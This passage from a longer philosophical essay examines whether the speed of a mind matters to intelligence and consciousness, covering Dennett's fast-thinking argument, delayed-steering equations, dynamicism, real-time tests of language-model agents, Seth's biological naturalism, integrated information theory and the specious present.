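Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, argues that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening soon enough to respond can't look after itself. He means speed relative to the creature's world. If everything that mattered happened a hundred times more slowly, an intelligent creature could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing, though it would then be helpless in our world.

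One of Dennett's examples is a brain in a two-dimensional world. On a flat surface, five points can't all be wired to one another without some wires crossing. Signals could take turns at the crossings, like cars at traffic lights, so a flat brain could still have any pattern of connections. But the waiting would slow it down, and Dennett concludes that a brain must use three dimensions to control a body as quickly as ours do.

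For similar reasons, he thought that an electronic computer might never run a brain's program fast enough. He cited Terrence Sejnowski's estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, 100,000 times as many as the parallel computers of the time. The supercomputer Fugaku performs several hundred times more operations per second than that estimate, but it still simulates a mouse's cortex more slowly than real time. So the estimate was too low for a simulation that models each neuron in detail, although a mind may not require that much detail.

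Dennett then compares two machines that run the same program, one of them a million times slower and built from beer cans and string. Only the fast one can guide a body through the world, so he says we may call it "literally a mind" and decline to call the slow one that. He denies that anything mysterious happens above a critical speed. Slowing down the outside world would have the same effect as speeding up the machine, "if that made sense".

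### Three claims about slow systems

There are three different claims one could make about Searle's room or the beer cans:

- **No mind:** a system that is slow enough has no mind.
- **Poor coping:** it has a mind, but one that copes badly with a world at normal speed.
- **Unreliable intuition:** our feeling that it has no mind is poor evidence either way.

The luminous room supports only the claim about intuition, since the dark room neither refuted nor confirmed Maxwell's theory. Intuitions about speed can also mislead us in the other direction. A climbing bean seems to search for its pole in a time-lapse film, but few people watching one grow in a garden would think so.

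Dennett's wording suggests that the slow machine has no mind, but his reasons support only the claim that it copes poorly. He thinks that slowing down the beer cans' surroundings would help, which means that slowness itself doesn't prevent them from having a mind. On his use of the word, the beer cans could gain a mind without any change inside them. This is reasonable if "mind" means an ability to deal with one's surroundings, since a slow runner can also become a winner when the other runners slow down. It would be very strange for a headache to begin that way. Dennett leaves consciousness to his other work, so his argument here isn't a reason to think that a slow system feels nothing.

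### Steering with slow reactions

A simple control problem shows how a slow system can fail even though it follows the right rule. A driver is trying to keep her car in the middle of a lane. Let x be the car's distance to the right of the middle. She steers back in proportion to this distance, but she responds to where the car was τ seconds ago:

dx/dt = −k·x(t − τ)

Here k is the strength of her correction. If k is 5 per second and she sees an error of 10 centimeters, the car moves back at 50 centimeters per second.

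Whether the error dies out depends on the product kτ. To find the limit, suppose that the car swings from side to side forever without the swings growing or shrinking, so that x = cos(ωt). Substituting this into the equation gives

ω·sin(ωt) = k·cos(ωt − ωτ)

The two sides are equal at all times if ωτ = π/2 and ω = k, because cos(a − π/2) equals sin(a). Steady swings therefore occur when kτ = π/2, or about 1.57. The driver's correction then comes a quarter of a cycle late, so she is steering hardest as the car crosses the middle. The swings shrink if kτ is between 0 and π/2 and grow if it is larger.

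With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, kτ = 5 × 0.2 = 1. If the car has been 10 centimeters to the right before she starts to correct, it swings to 5 centimeters on the left, then to about 2.4 centimeters on the right, and soon settles.

If her reactions alone become ten times slower, τ is 2 seconds and kτ is 10. She sees the car 10 centimeters to the right and keeps steering left for two seconds before responding to any change. By then the car is 90 centimeters to the left, and two seconds later it is more than 3 meters to the right.

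If the car and everything else around her also slow tenfold, the same steering moves the car sideways at a tenth of the speed. Then k is 0.5 per second, kτ is 1 again, and the car goes through the same positions as before, ten times more slowly.

The slow driver could also keep control of the car in a normal-speed world by steering a tenth as strongly, which again makes kτ equal to 1. But gusts of wind would still come as often. If a gust pushes the car off course every five seconds, a normal driver corrects most of the error within a second. The slow driver needs about ten seconds, so the next gust comes before she has recovered.

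Slowness doesn't always make performance worse, since the slowed participant in the stop-signal task almost always stopped in time.

### The argument from time

In 1995 Timothy van Gelder and Robert Port argued that theories of the mind should include real time from the start. They wanted to describe thinking with differential equations instead of symbols and rules. Philosophers call people with this view dynamicists.

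Van Gelder's best-known example is the governor that James Watt used to keep a steam engine at a constant speed. The engine turns a spindle with two weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down. An engineer could instead build a device that measures the speed, compares it with a target, calculates a correction and moves the valve. Van Gelder suggested that the mind may be more like Watt's governor, which adjusts continuously without separate steps, than like this device.

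The governor also shows how much has to change in a uniform slowdown. If the engine and spindle turn ten times more slowly, the spinning throws the arms outward with a hundredth of the force. Gravity pulls on them as before, so they hang lower and leave the valve open. For the governor to work as it did, gravity would have to be a hundredth as strong. A slowed person has the same problem, because she still falls at normal speed when she trips.

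Weiskopf's *The Place of Time in Cognition* (2004) examines the dynamicists' premise that cognitive processes "always unfold in real time". This could mean that the mind is in a different cognitive state at practically every instant, so a model with separate steps leaves out infinitely many states. Weiskopf replies that the brain's physical state changes at every instant, but that a chemical can drift a tiny distance between two neurons without changing what the person is thinking. Van Gelder and Port give the example of a tennis player responding to a ball that moves continuously. According to Weiskopf, she only needs to make distinctions good enough to hit it. Her nerves also carry signals to the brain as spikes, which are all-or-nothing events.

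The premise could also mean only that timing affects how well a system works. Weiskopf accepts this, since a listener who takes too long over one sentence will miss the next. But he holds that something can matter to an organism's success without helping to determine which mental states it has. He cites Zenon Pylyshyn's view that the time someone takes to divide 256 by 16 is a property of whatever carries out the division, and would still be one even if every possible system took the same time.

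Dynamicists also object that theories with symbols and rules need added assumptions about timing. Weiskopf finds the same kind of assumption in Decision Field Theory, a dynamical model that van Gelder praised. The model includes h, the time a person spends on each comparison between possible consequences, and its inventors chose h to fit their data.

Weiskopf's reply seems right about the driver. A two-second delay ruins her steering, but it needn't change what she wants or what she is trying to do. His reply is less decisive about experience. He argues partly that psychology should look for generalizations that cover many individuals, and perhaps both people and cats, which it couldn't do if mental states depended on fine details of timing. That is a good reason for psychologists to leave clock time out of their categories, but experience might still depend on it.

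Andy Clark suggested a middle position in 1998, in which the timing of a brain state can help determine which representation it is, so a rhythm in the brain could itself serve as a symbol. Weiskopf thinks supporters of symbolic theories should take this seriously, but expects dynamicists to reject it because it treats time as a feature of the machinery and not of thinking itself.

The implications of Clark's proposal for a slowed brain depend on which features of a rhythm give it meaning. Suppose a rhythm of 40 cycles per second has its meaning because exactly five of its cycles fit into each cycle of a slower rhythm. In a brain running at a tenth of the speed, the two rhythms run at 4 and 0.8 cycles per second. The ratio is still five, so the rhythm keeps its meaning. If the meaning depends instead on the absolute rate of 40 cycles per second, the slowed brain loses it. But every process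 that responds to the rhythm has slowed too, so nothing inside the brain would treat the rhythm differently.

### Whether the slowed mind is a functional isomorph

Suppose Ann's slowed twin, who runs at a tenth of Ann's speed, lives in surroundings that don't slow down. When people talk to her at 150 words per minute, the speech is like 1,500 words per minute relative to her own processing, in voices more than three octaves too high. She probably understands nothing. If someone plays her the same speech ten times more slowly, she understands it as well as Ann does and gives the same answer, also ten times more slowly.

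If we describe the inputs step by step, the twin has the same dependency relations as Ann and the same dispositions to respond to any series of inputs. She differs from Ann in what she can do in a given amount of time, such as answer within a second.

It seems better to say that the twin has Ann's organization and receives different inputs. If these clock-time abilities were part of the organization, hers would differ from Ann's even if the whole world slowed down with her, since she would still take more than a second to answer.

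On this view, the twin stops being Ann's functional isomorph when the next syllable reaches her too early in her processing, like the outside clicks in the three-neuron circuit. But she is still an isomorph of a normal-speed Ann in a world running ten times faster. Organizational invariance implies that the twin has the same experiences as that other Ann, who would presumably find her surroundings bewilderingly fast. The principle therefore doesn't imply that a slowed mind in a normal world would feel normal, or that it would feel nothing.

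Chalmers makes an exception for mental properties that depend partly on the environment. Someone who knows a fact no longer knows it if we move her to a place where it isn't true, even if nothing in her brain has changed. A slowed mind loses some knowledge in this way without moving. Suppose Ann needs 0.2 seconds to see that a traffic light is green and her slowed twin needs 2 seconds. If the light changes one second after they look, Ann briefly knows that it is green, but the twin's belief that it is green is already false when she forms it. The twin still knows facts that change more slowly, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

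Chalmers says that a system's organization determines as much of such knowledge as the brain does, and that the environment determines the rest. This fits the claim that the slowed twin copes poorly. Because she is slow, she loses many skills and most of her knowledge of things that change quickly, but invariance still applies to mental properties that depend only on her internal state.

### Language models in games that don't wait

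Slowing down the world does make sense in a computer game, so researchers can run a version of Dennett's thought experiment with language models. Agents are programs that let a language model choose actions and receive the results. In most tests of agents, the world is paused while the model reasons.

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used three games that continue while the model reasons. The player crosses a road in Freeway, steers a growing snake toward food in Snake, and prepares meals with a partner in Overcooked. The researchers measured time in tokens, allowing the model 32,000 per step at the slowest speed and 4,000 at the fastest. If the model had not chosen an action by the next step, the game used a default, such as continuing in the same direction.

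An agent that reasoned without a time limit scored 0.92 out of 1 in the slowest games and 0.05 in the fastest. In one game of Snake, the snake had moved by the time the agent finished its plan, and following the plan ran the snake into a wall. A second agent always answered within one step and did equally well at every speed, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. A combination of the two did better. One model reasoned at length while another read its unfinished reasoning and acted on time, and the score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 as the games sped up.

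Wen and colleagues also ran the games in wall-clock time, with one step every six minutes. The agent without a time limit scored 0.12 in Freeway, 0.04 in Snake and zero in Overcooked. A game at this pace would seem almost motionless to a person, but it was too fast for a model that took about 0.05 seconds per token and often needed more than 8,000 tokens.

*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compares different ways of training one small model. In one of the games, a frog has to cross a busy road and come back. The table gives the percentage of games the model won.

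| How the researchers trained the model | 400 tokens per step | 200 | 100 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a game that waits | 49.2 | 8.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| With reasoning cut off in time for each step | 97.2 | 27.8 | 27.3 | 24.2 |
| In a game that keeps going and gradually speeds up | 94.6 | 91.8 | 88.3 | 69.3 |

The model from the waiting game is the closest to Ann's twin. It never lost by choosing a bad move at any of the four speeds. All its losses came from cars that hit the frog while the model was still reasoning. Its rules for choosing a move stayed the same, and only the speed of the traffic relative to its reasoning changed. Schneider and colleagues point out that if each step lasts long enough, a game that keeps going while the model reasons becomes the same as one that waits.

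The model with the cut-off always moved in time, but at 50 tokens per step it lost 75.8 percent of its games through bad moves.

The researchers started the model in the last row at 1,600 tokens per step and reduced this number during training. The model also received each new position while it was still reasoning, so it could revise its decision before acting. Unlike slowing down the traffic, this remedy changes the model itself. The retrained model copes with a fast world because its dispositions are different, much as the slow driver copes if she learns to steer more gently. Schneider and colleagues note that their method requires control over the speed of the surroundings, which nobody has outside a simulation. They tested only one model, in simple games with time measured in tokens, so the exact percentages may not apply to other agents.

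More recent tests involve other agents and other software. In *ROAR* (2026), several agents play a shooting game that moves on at fixed intervals whether or not they have finished reasoning, so a slow agent doesn't hold up the others. *Gaia2* (2026) gives agents a simulated set of apps in which events such as a message from a friend can occur at scheduled times. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), on agents that operate ordinary computer programs, criticizes existing tests for not distinguishing between missing a change, acting on an outdated decision and acting too late. A faster model would help with all three failures, but they need different remedies. For example, a model that looks at the screen more often might still click too late.

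### Whether language models track elapsed time

An agent could partly make up for being slow if it knew how much time had passed. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested this with conversations in which a model had already looked something up and the user asked about it again later. After an hour, the model should usually check a stock price again, but not the radius of the Earth. Without timestamps, the models agreed with human judges about as often as random guessing would, which is 50 percent on the researchers' scale. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65 percent, so the models must also have been bad at using information about time when they had it.

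Models can also be wrong about how long their own work takes. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models to estimate how long they would take on 68 tasks. GPT-5's estimates were typically too long by a factor of 6.1, and GPT-4o's by a factor of 3.6. GPT-4o also estimated 42 seconds for completed work that had taken 8. Two smaller models' estimates were closer on average but had no significant relation to how long each task took.

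These models are no longer the newest, and later ones may estimate better. But part of the difficulty is missing information rather than a lack of ability. Garikaparthi gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-center chip and 20 on a home computer. The text doesn't indicate which of these the model is running on.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They found that models have some awareness of passing time, which they explain by a link between token counts and seconds. The models could also shorten their answers when a user was in a hurry. Performance varied with model size and reasoning ability.

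Counting tokens to estimate elapsed time is like using a clock inside the system. If a server becomes ten times slower, the model still produces the same number of tokens, so its estimate will be too short by a factor of ten. The model can't detect the error from the tokens alone, because they are the same as before. *ChronoState* (2026) therefore supplies the elapsed time from outside, through a channel separate from the visible prompt. A model with access to an outside clock receives a different input when its server slows down, so it can act differently.

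## An algorithm with a million years between two steps

Slowing a language model's server doesn't by itself change the text the model writes. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) mentions in passing that only the order of steps matters to the kind of computation digital computers carry out. He builds an argument on this in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, a 2026 essay in the magazine Noema. He writes that there could be "a microsecond or a million years" between two steps and the algorithm would still be the same.

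Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. His main target is computational functionalism, which he defines as the view that computations of some kind are sufficient for consciousness. By computation he means what a Turing machine does, which is to rearrange symbols one step at a time according to a finite set of rules. His argument from time goes roughly like this:

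1. An algorithm consists of steps in a certain order. How long they take makes no difference to which algorithm it is.
2. A living brain depends on continuous physical time, because its cells have to work constantly against decay.
3. Conscious experience is continuous too. It flows and doesn't jump from one state to the next.
4. So an algorithm leaves out something about time that matters to both brains and experiences.
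5. So running the right algorithm is probably not enough for consciousness.

The last step also assumes that consciousness requires whatever the algorithm leaves out. An algorithm also leaves out a brain's weight, and nobody counts that against computational functionalism. Seth offers the argument as evidence, not proof.

### What an algorithm leaves out

The first premise is true of Turing machines and of Chalmers's combinatorial-state automata. Suppose a simulated brain goes through 10,000 steps per simulated second, as the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku does, but with a million years between steps. One simulated second would take ten billion years, and the computation would still be the same.

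But an algorithm, like a CSA, fixes how many steps one process takes relative to another. It doesn't determine what the machine does between steps. The million years could separate every pair of consecutive steps, which would be a uniform slowdown, or only one pair, which would be a shared time change. Either way, no part of the program gets ahead of another.

Other formal models do include durations. In the early 1990s the computer scientists Rajeev Alur and David Dill introduced timed automata, which have a limited number of states and one or more clocks. The clocks all run at the same rate, and the rules can depend on what they show. Neuron C from the circuit of three neurons, which fires if two signals arrive within 1 millisecond of each other, needs two states and one clock, z:

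- When C is resting, a signal sets z to 0 and C starts waiting.
- When C is waiting, a second signal makes it fire and return to rest, provided that z is at most 1 millisecond.
- If z passes 1 millisecond first, C returns to rest without firing.

A machine that let a million years pass between the two signals and then fired would not be implementing this automaton.

If the whole circuit slows tenfold, every time limit is multiplied by ten, so C's becomes 10 milliseconds. Strictly, the result is a different timed automaton, but it allows the same sequences of events, with every time multiplied by ten. As with differential equations, one could describe this as a change in the unit of time. Changing only one limit can't be described this way.

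The first premise therefore counts against one family of formalisms, not against functional organization as such. Seth more or less agrees. He points out that the earliest computers were analog devices that worked in continuous time, and says such alternatives are compatible with functionalism in general. Kleiner makes the same point formally in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article. Hilary Putnam's original definition of functionalism describes an organism as a probabilistic automaton. Kleiner replaces the automaton with any mathematical description, which would allow timed automata and differential equations.

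Ruffini argues in *Computation & Consciousness* that the whole dispute rests on an ambiguity in the mathematical meaning of "computation". This seems right about the argument from time, since whether computation ignores duration depends on the definition we choose. But the choice matters in practice, because conventional AI runs on digital computers, whose programs leave out duration.

### Whether a brain could wait

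In one sense, a brain depends no more on absolute speed than an algorithm does, because slowing all its processes by the same factor doesn't change the order of its states. Its equations even allow every process to stop for a million years and then resume from the same state.

Seth would reply that a living thing cannot stop, because it has to keep resisting decay. A neuron, for example, keeps different concentrations of ions inside and outside its membrane. Ions leak across, and pumps move them back. Let x be the size of this difference, with 1 as the normal value:

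dx/dt = p − a·x

Here p is the rate of pumping and a is the rate of leaking. Suppose for illustration that both are 1 per minute, so that x stays at 1. If only the pumps stop, x falls below 1 percent of its normal value within five minutes, and the neuron can no longer work. If the pumps and the leak both become a million times slower, or both stop, x stays at 1.

So a pause is fatal because decay continues while repair stops, which changes their relative timing. When decay stops too, some living things can survive the pause. Clinics have kept human embryos frozen for decades, and some have grown into healthy children after thawing. But an embryo a few days old has no brain, and a whole brain is much harder to freeze without damage. Milder cooling doesn't slow everything equally either, as the crab's ion channels showed. So Seth is right that nobody can change the speed of a real metabolism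 at will, but that doesn't show that a uniformly slowed brain would lack experience.

Computers also have to resist decay. In most of them, each bit of main memory is a small electric charge that leaks away, and the chip typically restores it about every 64 milliseconds. Seth acknowledges that keeping 1s as 1s and 0s as 0s takes energy, and says that computation exists outside time but computers do not. A computer that waited a million years between steps would need upkeep the whole time.

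In a brain, unlike a computer running a program, upkeep can affect the processing itself. Seth cites a finding by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels that some neurons apparently fire spikes to clear metabolic waste. Suppose a neuron does this every 200 milliseconds. If its other signals slow tenfold and its metabolism doesn't, the cleaning spikes come ten times as often relative to those signals, and other neurons may respond differently. If its metabolism slows tenfold too, the pattern stays the same. An accurate description of such a brain's functional organization may therefore have to include its metabolism, but it needn't include clock time.

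Seth concludes from examples like this that no silicon chip could perfectly replace a neuron, so the neuron-replacement thought experiment fails at its first step. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a reply on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, objects that this doesn't address Chalmers's conclusion, which is about functional isomorphs and doesn't imply that one can be made of silicon. Even if only living cells could have a brain's organization, a living brain that slowed down as a whole could still be an isomorph of its normal self.

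Seth also has a positive reason for connecting experience to metabolism. He thinks that perception consists of the brain's best guesses about its surroundings and its body, that the brain continuously reduces its prediction errors, and that the same process extends to how single cells keep themselves alive. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, accepts biological naturalism but doubts this argument for it, because much of what animals do isn't for reducing surprise. Some corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea all at once, which works only if their neighbors do so at the same time. A coral never finds out whether it got the timing right, so good timing can't make its later sensations more predictable. The timing that matters to the coral is relative to other corals.

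### The version that survives

A brain's sequence of states, like an algorithm's, is the same at any speed. Seth's argument therefore doesn't support the strongest conclusion one might draw from it, that a process cannot be conscious if its sequence of states doesn't depend on speed. The third premise doesn't change this, since a film made of still frames also seems to flow.

The argument still holds in a conditional form. An algorithm doesn't determine the pace, steadiness or continuity of the process that carries it out, so if consciousness requires any of these, running the right algorithm is not enough to produce it. A computational functionalist has to accept that a mind with a million years between its steps could have the same experience as one with a microsecond between them. Many people will find this absurd, but the luminous room thought experiment gives us a reason not to trust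 such reactions to very slow systems.

The conditional argument needs a reason to believe that consciousness requires one of these things, and several commentators think Seth doesn't give one. The blog post on Seth's article reports a reply by Leonard Dung, who reduces Seth's case to two premises and a conclusion. The premises are that only living systems can have a certain feature and that consciousness requires it, and the conclusion is that only living systems can be conscious. If the feature is dependence on continuous physical time, both premises are hard to defend.

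On the first point, Kleiner points out that some brain-like hardware, such as that of the BrainScaleS project, already uses continuous processes and fine-grained timing. The project's later chips run much faster than a brain. A machine can therefore depend on continuous physical time without being alive or depending on a particular speed.

On the second, Matthias Michel argues in his reply to Seth that many biological processes are unconscious, such as digesting food, fighting infections and sleeping dreamlessly. Steve Fleming and Nicholas Shea likewise ask for a test of whether Seth's proposed features are present only when consciousness is. A neuron's pumps keep working under general anesthesia. This doesn't show that their work is unnecessary for consciousness, because something can be necessary for consciousness and also present without it, as oxygen is for us. But it means that the constant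 work against decay gives no positive evidence about what makes the difference between being awake and being unconscious.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel presents a different challenge in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* Intelligent aliens have plausibly evolved from many different materials, and it would be strange if only we and a few of them were conscious. The argument extends to speed. Aliens on a cold planet might have a whole chemistry that runs at a tenth of the speed of ours. They would build cities, argue about philosophy and report headaches, only more slowly. It would be arbitrary to deny them experience because of their pace. Seth could agree, since they are alive and continuously resist decay.

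Schwitzgebel also notes that digital computers are fast enough to approximate continuous and parallel processes well. A machine that updates a thousand neurons one at a time can keep up with a thousand working at once if it is a thousand times faster. He leaves open that consciousness might need real parallelism, but puts the burden of proof on those who say it does. *Diverse Intelligence*, another reply to Seth, is more skeptical and considers it very unlikely that anyone can convincingly limit which materials could support consciousness.

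Kleiner suggests that Seth could avoid some of these problems by defining biological naturalism as the view that no single mathematical description captures what all conscious organisms have in common. The argument from time would do little to support this version. Even if consciousness depends on clock time, a mathematical description can include it, for example in a differential equation with rates in milliseconds.

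### Biological computation

Milinkovic and Aru, in *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, agree with Seth that brains don't work like digital computers, but they prefer to broaden the idea of computation rather than abandon it. In the talk, Borjan Milinkovic says that for living systems "computational time is physical time", and that digital systems only approximate this. He also argues that energy limits shape what a brain computes, rather than just slowing it down. Some neurons, for example, send smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes, which uses less energy and can carry more information per second. Dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, can detect the order in which those inputs arrive.

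Milinkovic and Aru propose three conditions that a conscious machine would have to meet. It must combine continuous and discrete processes, its small-scale and large-scale activity must depend closely on each other, and its structure and activity must shape each other. They say these conditions are at best necessary. According to Research in Estonia (2026), the practical implication is that we need new kinds of machines, whose computing depends on real-time physics and energy.

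None of the three conditions requires a particular speed. A human brain uses about 20 watts. If everything in it slowed tenfold, including its energy supply, it would use 2 watts, but each spike would use as much energy as before. The same ways of saving energy would still work, and the brain would meet all three conditions. Changing relative timing would matter more, because a dendrite that detects order can respond differently when one input is delayed relative to another. Their view therefore distinguishes brains from digital computers without giving a clear reason to distinguish fast brains from slow ones.

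### Functions that are not computations

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini has developed non-computational functionalism, the view that a mind depends on its functional organization but that some of the functions are not computations. Seth lists possible examples in the brain, including electromagnetic fields, chemicals that diffuse freely between neurons, and fine-grained timing relations.

As with Clark's proposal about brain rhythms, what this implies for a slowed brain depends on whether the function involves a ratio or an absolute interval, such as one signal arriving 5 milliseconds before another. If only one signal is late, either kind of function may fail.

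Seth thinks that this kind of functionalism makes conscious AI harder to achieve, because functions other than computations tend to need particular materials. The blog post argues against this, since a computer can emit heat or hold a door open, and neither is a computation or requires a special material. Timing seems to be another such function, because a chip can deliver one signal 5 milliseconds before another just as a neuron can. If consciousness depended on such intervals, a fast computer might have it while a slower one running the same program did not. This is not the conclusion Seth wants, because clock time would matter even though being alive did not.

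Seth also mentions a proposal by the philosopher Wanja Wiese, roughly that a conscious system's computational dynamics must match its physical dynamics. A brain slowed as a whole would presumably still meet this requirement. The mouse simulation on Fugaku might not, because all simulated milliseconds represent the same length of time, but the machine probably takes longer to compute those with more neural activity.

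### Integrated information theory

Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) identifies an experience with the structure of causes and effects inside a physical system. Φ measures how much integrated information the structure contains. *From cacophony to hierarchy* describes IIT as a theory about what a physical system can do to itself, something an abstract state machine doesn't capture. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) notes that functionalism about consciousness is false if IIT is right.

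IIT requires a choice of time step, because a system's parts may affect one another over 10 milliseconds but not over 1 or 100. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) explains that only the most integrated structure counts in the theory, at a single grain of space and time. For example, two units, A and B, might each copy the other's state every 10 milliseconds. Over 10 milliseconds, each unit's next state depends on the other's current state, so the pair forms a whole. Over 20 milliseconds they swap states twice and each returns to its original state, so they look like two separate units with no effect on each other.

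If the pair becomes ten times slower, the units swap every 100 milliseconds. The best grain moves from 10 milliseconds to 100, and the structure at that grain is the same as before. IIT therefore seems to imply that a uniform slowdown leaves the experience unchanged. If only B slows down and copies A every 20 milliseconds, A has no effect on B in half of the 10-millisecond intervals, so the structure changes. During a long pause, each unit keeps its own state, so the two have no effect on each other over any interval within the pause. IIT then seems to imply that the pair has no unified experience until it starts again.

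The theory is much less favorable to digital computers. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, compared small systems of logical units with a basic stored-program computer that simulated them. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes one case, in which a computer of 117 logic gates simulates a system of four. The four gates form an integrated whole. The computer reproduces their behavior, but it has no integrated information as a whole, and the small parts of it that have some are unrelated to the system it simulates. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could simulate our behavior, and possibly our neurons, without having our experiences.

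Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, expected that a computer running a faithful simulation of a brain would experience next to nothing, because it would break up into many tiny systems at the very fast timescale of its clock. Slowing the clock would produce the same tiny systems at a slower timescale, so the computer's speed would make no difference to how much it experienced.

IIT conflicts with organizational invariance only in some cases. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) compares three systems of three units each, which produce the same outputs from the same inputs and go through equivalent sequences of overall states. One forms a single whole with a Φ of 21.01. Another, whose connections run only forward from one unit to the other two, splits into smaller pieces. Chalmers can accept this, because units with different connections have different dependency relations,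 so the systems are not isomorphs. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) also allows that a silicon brain would be conscious as we are if its physical causal structure were similar enough. The two views conflict over simulations such as the 117-gate computer. For Chalmers, stored states that cause one another's next states in the right way are enough for consciousness, and for IIT they are not.

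*Life as Plasmas* adds a condition closer to Seth's, that a physical system must maintain its causal power despite constantly losing energy and order. Slowing the loss and the maintenance equally would leave the balance between them unchanged, as with the neuron's pumps.

The table lists what each view seems to imply for a living brain and for a digital simulation of it, assuming their surroundings change speed with them.

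| View | All of the brain slows alike | One part of the brain slows | Digital simulation, at any speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational functionalism | Same experience | May differ if the steps change | Same experience if the steps are right |
| Seth's biological naturalism | Probably the same, if the brain could survive it | May differ, and may be fatal | Probably no experience |
| Milinkovic and Aru's biological computation | Still meets the three conditions | May change what the brain computes | Doesn't meet the conditions |
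| Piccinini's non-computational functionalism | Same if the functions involve ratios, possibly different if they involve milliseconds | May differ | Depends on whether the machine itself performs the functions |
| Integrated information theory | Same structure at a slower grain | Structure may change even if behavior doesn't | Next to no experience |

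## The experience of duration in a slowed computation

Seth's argument from time relies partly on the claim that conscious experience flows. The usual example is a melody. A listener hears the first note give way to the second, rather than just hearing one and then the other, so she seems to be aware of both.

Suppose a simulated listener hears a simulated piano play four notes per second. An engineer then runs the whole simulation, piano included, a thousand times slower, so each note takes 250 seconds of clock time. The listener still goes through the same states in the same order and says that the tune sounds normal. Organizational invariance implies that she is right. But on some accounts of temporal experience, the experience of hearing a melody is itself extended in time, which makes it less obvious that she hears a melody at all.

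### The specious present

William James argued in 1890 that the present we experience has duration, unlike the mathematical present. He called it the specious present, a term E. R. Clay had introduced in 1882, and wrote that it is "no knife-edge, but a saddle-back". It is long enough to contain a movement or a change of note. The philosopher Barry Dainton thinks it lasts about a second at most. We can suppose that the listener's specious present lasts half a second at normal speed, which is long enough for two notes.

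The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) explains that having experiences one after another is not enough to experience them as a succession. If one person hears C and another then hears D, neither hears C followed by D, and it isn't obvious why it should help if the same person has both experiences. Three accounts try to address this problem.

On the cinematic account, experience consists of snapshots that contain no change, like the frames of a film, and something else, perhaps memory, has to explain why we seem to hear change. Slowing the simulation leaves the snapshots and their order unchanged, and it slows whatever produces the appearance of change by the same factor. A 24-frame-per-second film would look like a slide show to a viewer at normal speed if each frame stayed on the screen for 42 seconds, but there is no viewer at normal speed inside the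 slowed listener.

On the retentional account, each state of awareness is momentary but presents a stretch of time. C. D. Broad held a view of this kind in 1923. According to *Time Perception* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Edmund Husserl's version includes an awareness of what is strictly present, just past and about to happen. When the note D sounds, the listener's state presents D as present and C as just past. The slowed listener goes through the same states, so each presents the same half second of melody, however long the next state takes to arrive.

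This account requires awareness of C and D at a single moment. A computer may update the neurons that retain C well before those that respond to D, but both results can belong to the same moment of simulated time, as in the mouse cortex simulation.

The philosopher Geoffrey Lee (2013) defends a related view, atomism, in *Subjective Duration*. An atom of experience takes a little time, because the brain processes behind it do, but it has no shorter experiences as parts. Lee argues that the brain receives information about C and D at different times and must combine it into a representation that exists all at once, which he takes to be the basis of the experience. An atom that takes 50 milliseconds at normal speed would take 50 seconds in the slowed listener, with the same content.

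On the extensional account, which Dainton defends, the experience of hearing C give way to D is itself extended in time and has the experiences of C and D as parts. If the notes are C, D and E, the experiences of C–D and D–E overlap by sharing a single experience of D. This fits the natural thought that our awareness of a change unfolds at the same time as the change.

The slowed listener's experience of two notes takes 500 seconds. The simulated notes take just as long, so the experience still runs alongside them. But parts of the experience that are more than eight minutes apart have to belong to one specious present, and an extensionalist might doubt that they can.

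### If the limit were half a second of clock time

Suppose that two experiences can belong to the same specious present only if they occur within half a second of each other by an ordinary clock. When the simulation slows by a factor of k, each present holds 500/k milliseconds of music. Each note lasts 250 milliseconds of simulated time, so when k is greater than 2, a present is shorter than a note and may not include a change of note. The share of presents that do include one is (500/k)/250, or 2/k.

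| Slowdown | Music in each present | Presents that include a change of note |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 ms | All |
| 10 times | 50 ms | 20% |
| 100 times | 5 ms | 2% |
| 1,000 times | 0.5 ms | 0.2% |

In the last row, a present holds less than a quarter of one vibration of the A above middle C, so it is hard to see how the listener could hear even a pitch. She would have a long series of experiences but almost no experience of one thing following another. Yet she would hum along and say that the tune rises at the end. If someone in the simulation asked whether she heard each note follow the one before, she would say yes.

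An extensionalist who accepts the clock limit therefore has to reject organizational invariance. The slowed listener is an isomorph of the normal one, but she hears fragments where the other hears a melody. Chalmers's Dancing Qualia argument doesn't exclude this, because he makes an exception for speed. The result would still be strange, because the engineer could slow the simulation by 1 percent at a time, and the melody would gradually fade from her experience while she went on praising it, like Joe at the basketball game.

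The other option is to measure the limit by the system's own processes, so that the slowed listener's specious present lasts 500 seconds. This seems better, and it requires the extensionalist to give up very little. Everyone who has reported on their specious present had a brain that ran at about the same speed, so "half a second" and "as long as a certain amount of neural processing takes" fit the evidence equally well. A fever or a chill could in principle show which description is right, but it changes the brain's speed only slightly, and philosophers don't agree on how long the specious present is. Dainton also treats the flow of experience as a basic feature, so his account has no mechanism that ties the limit to clock time.

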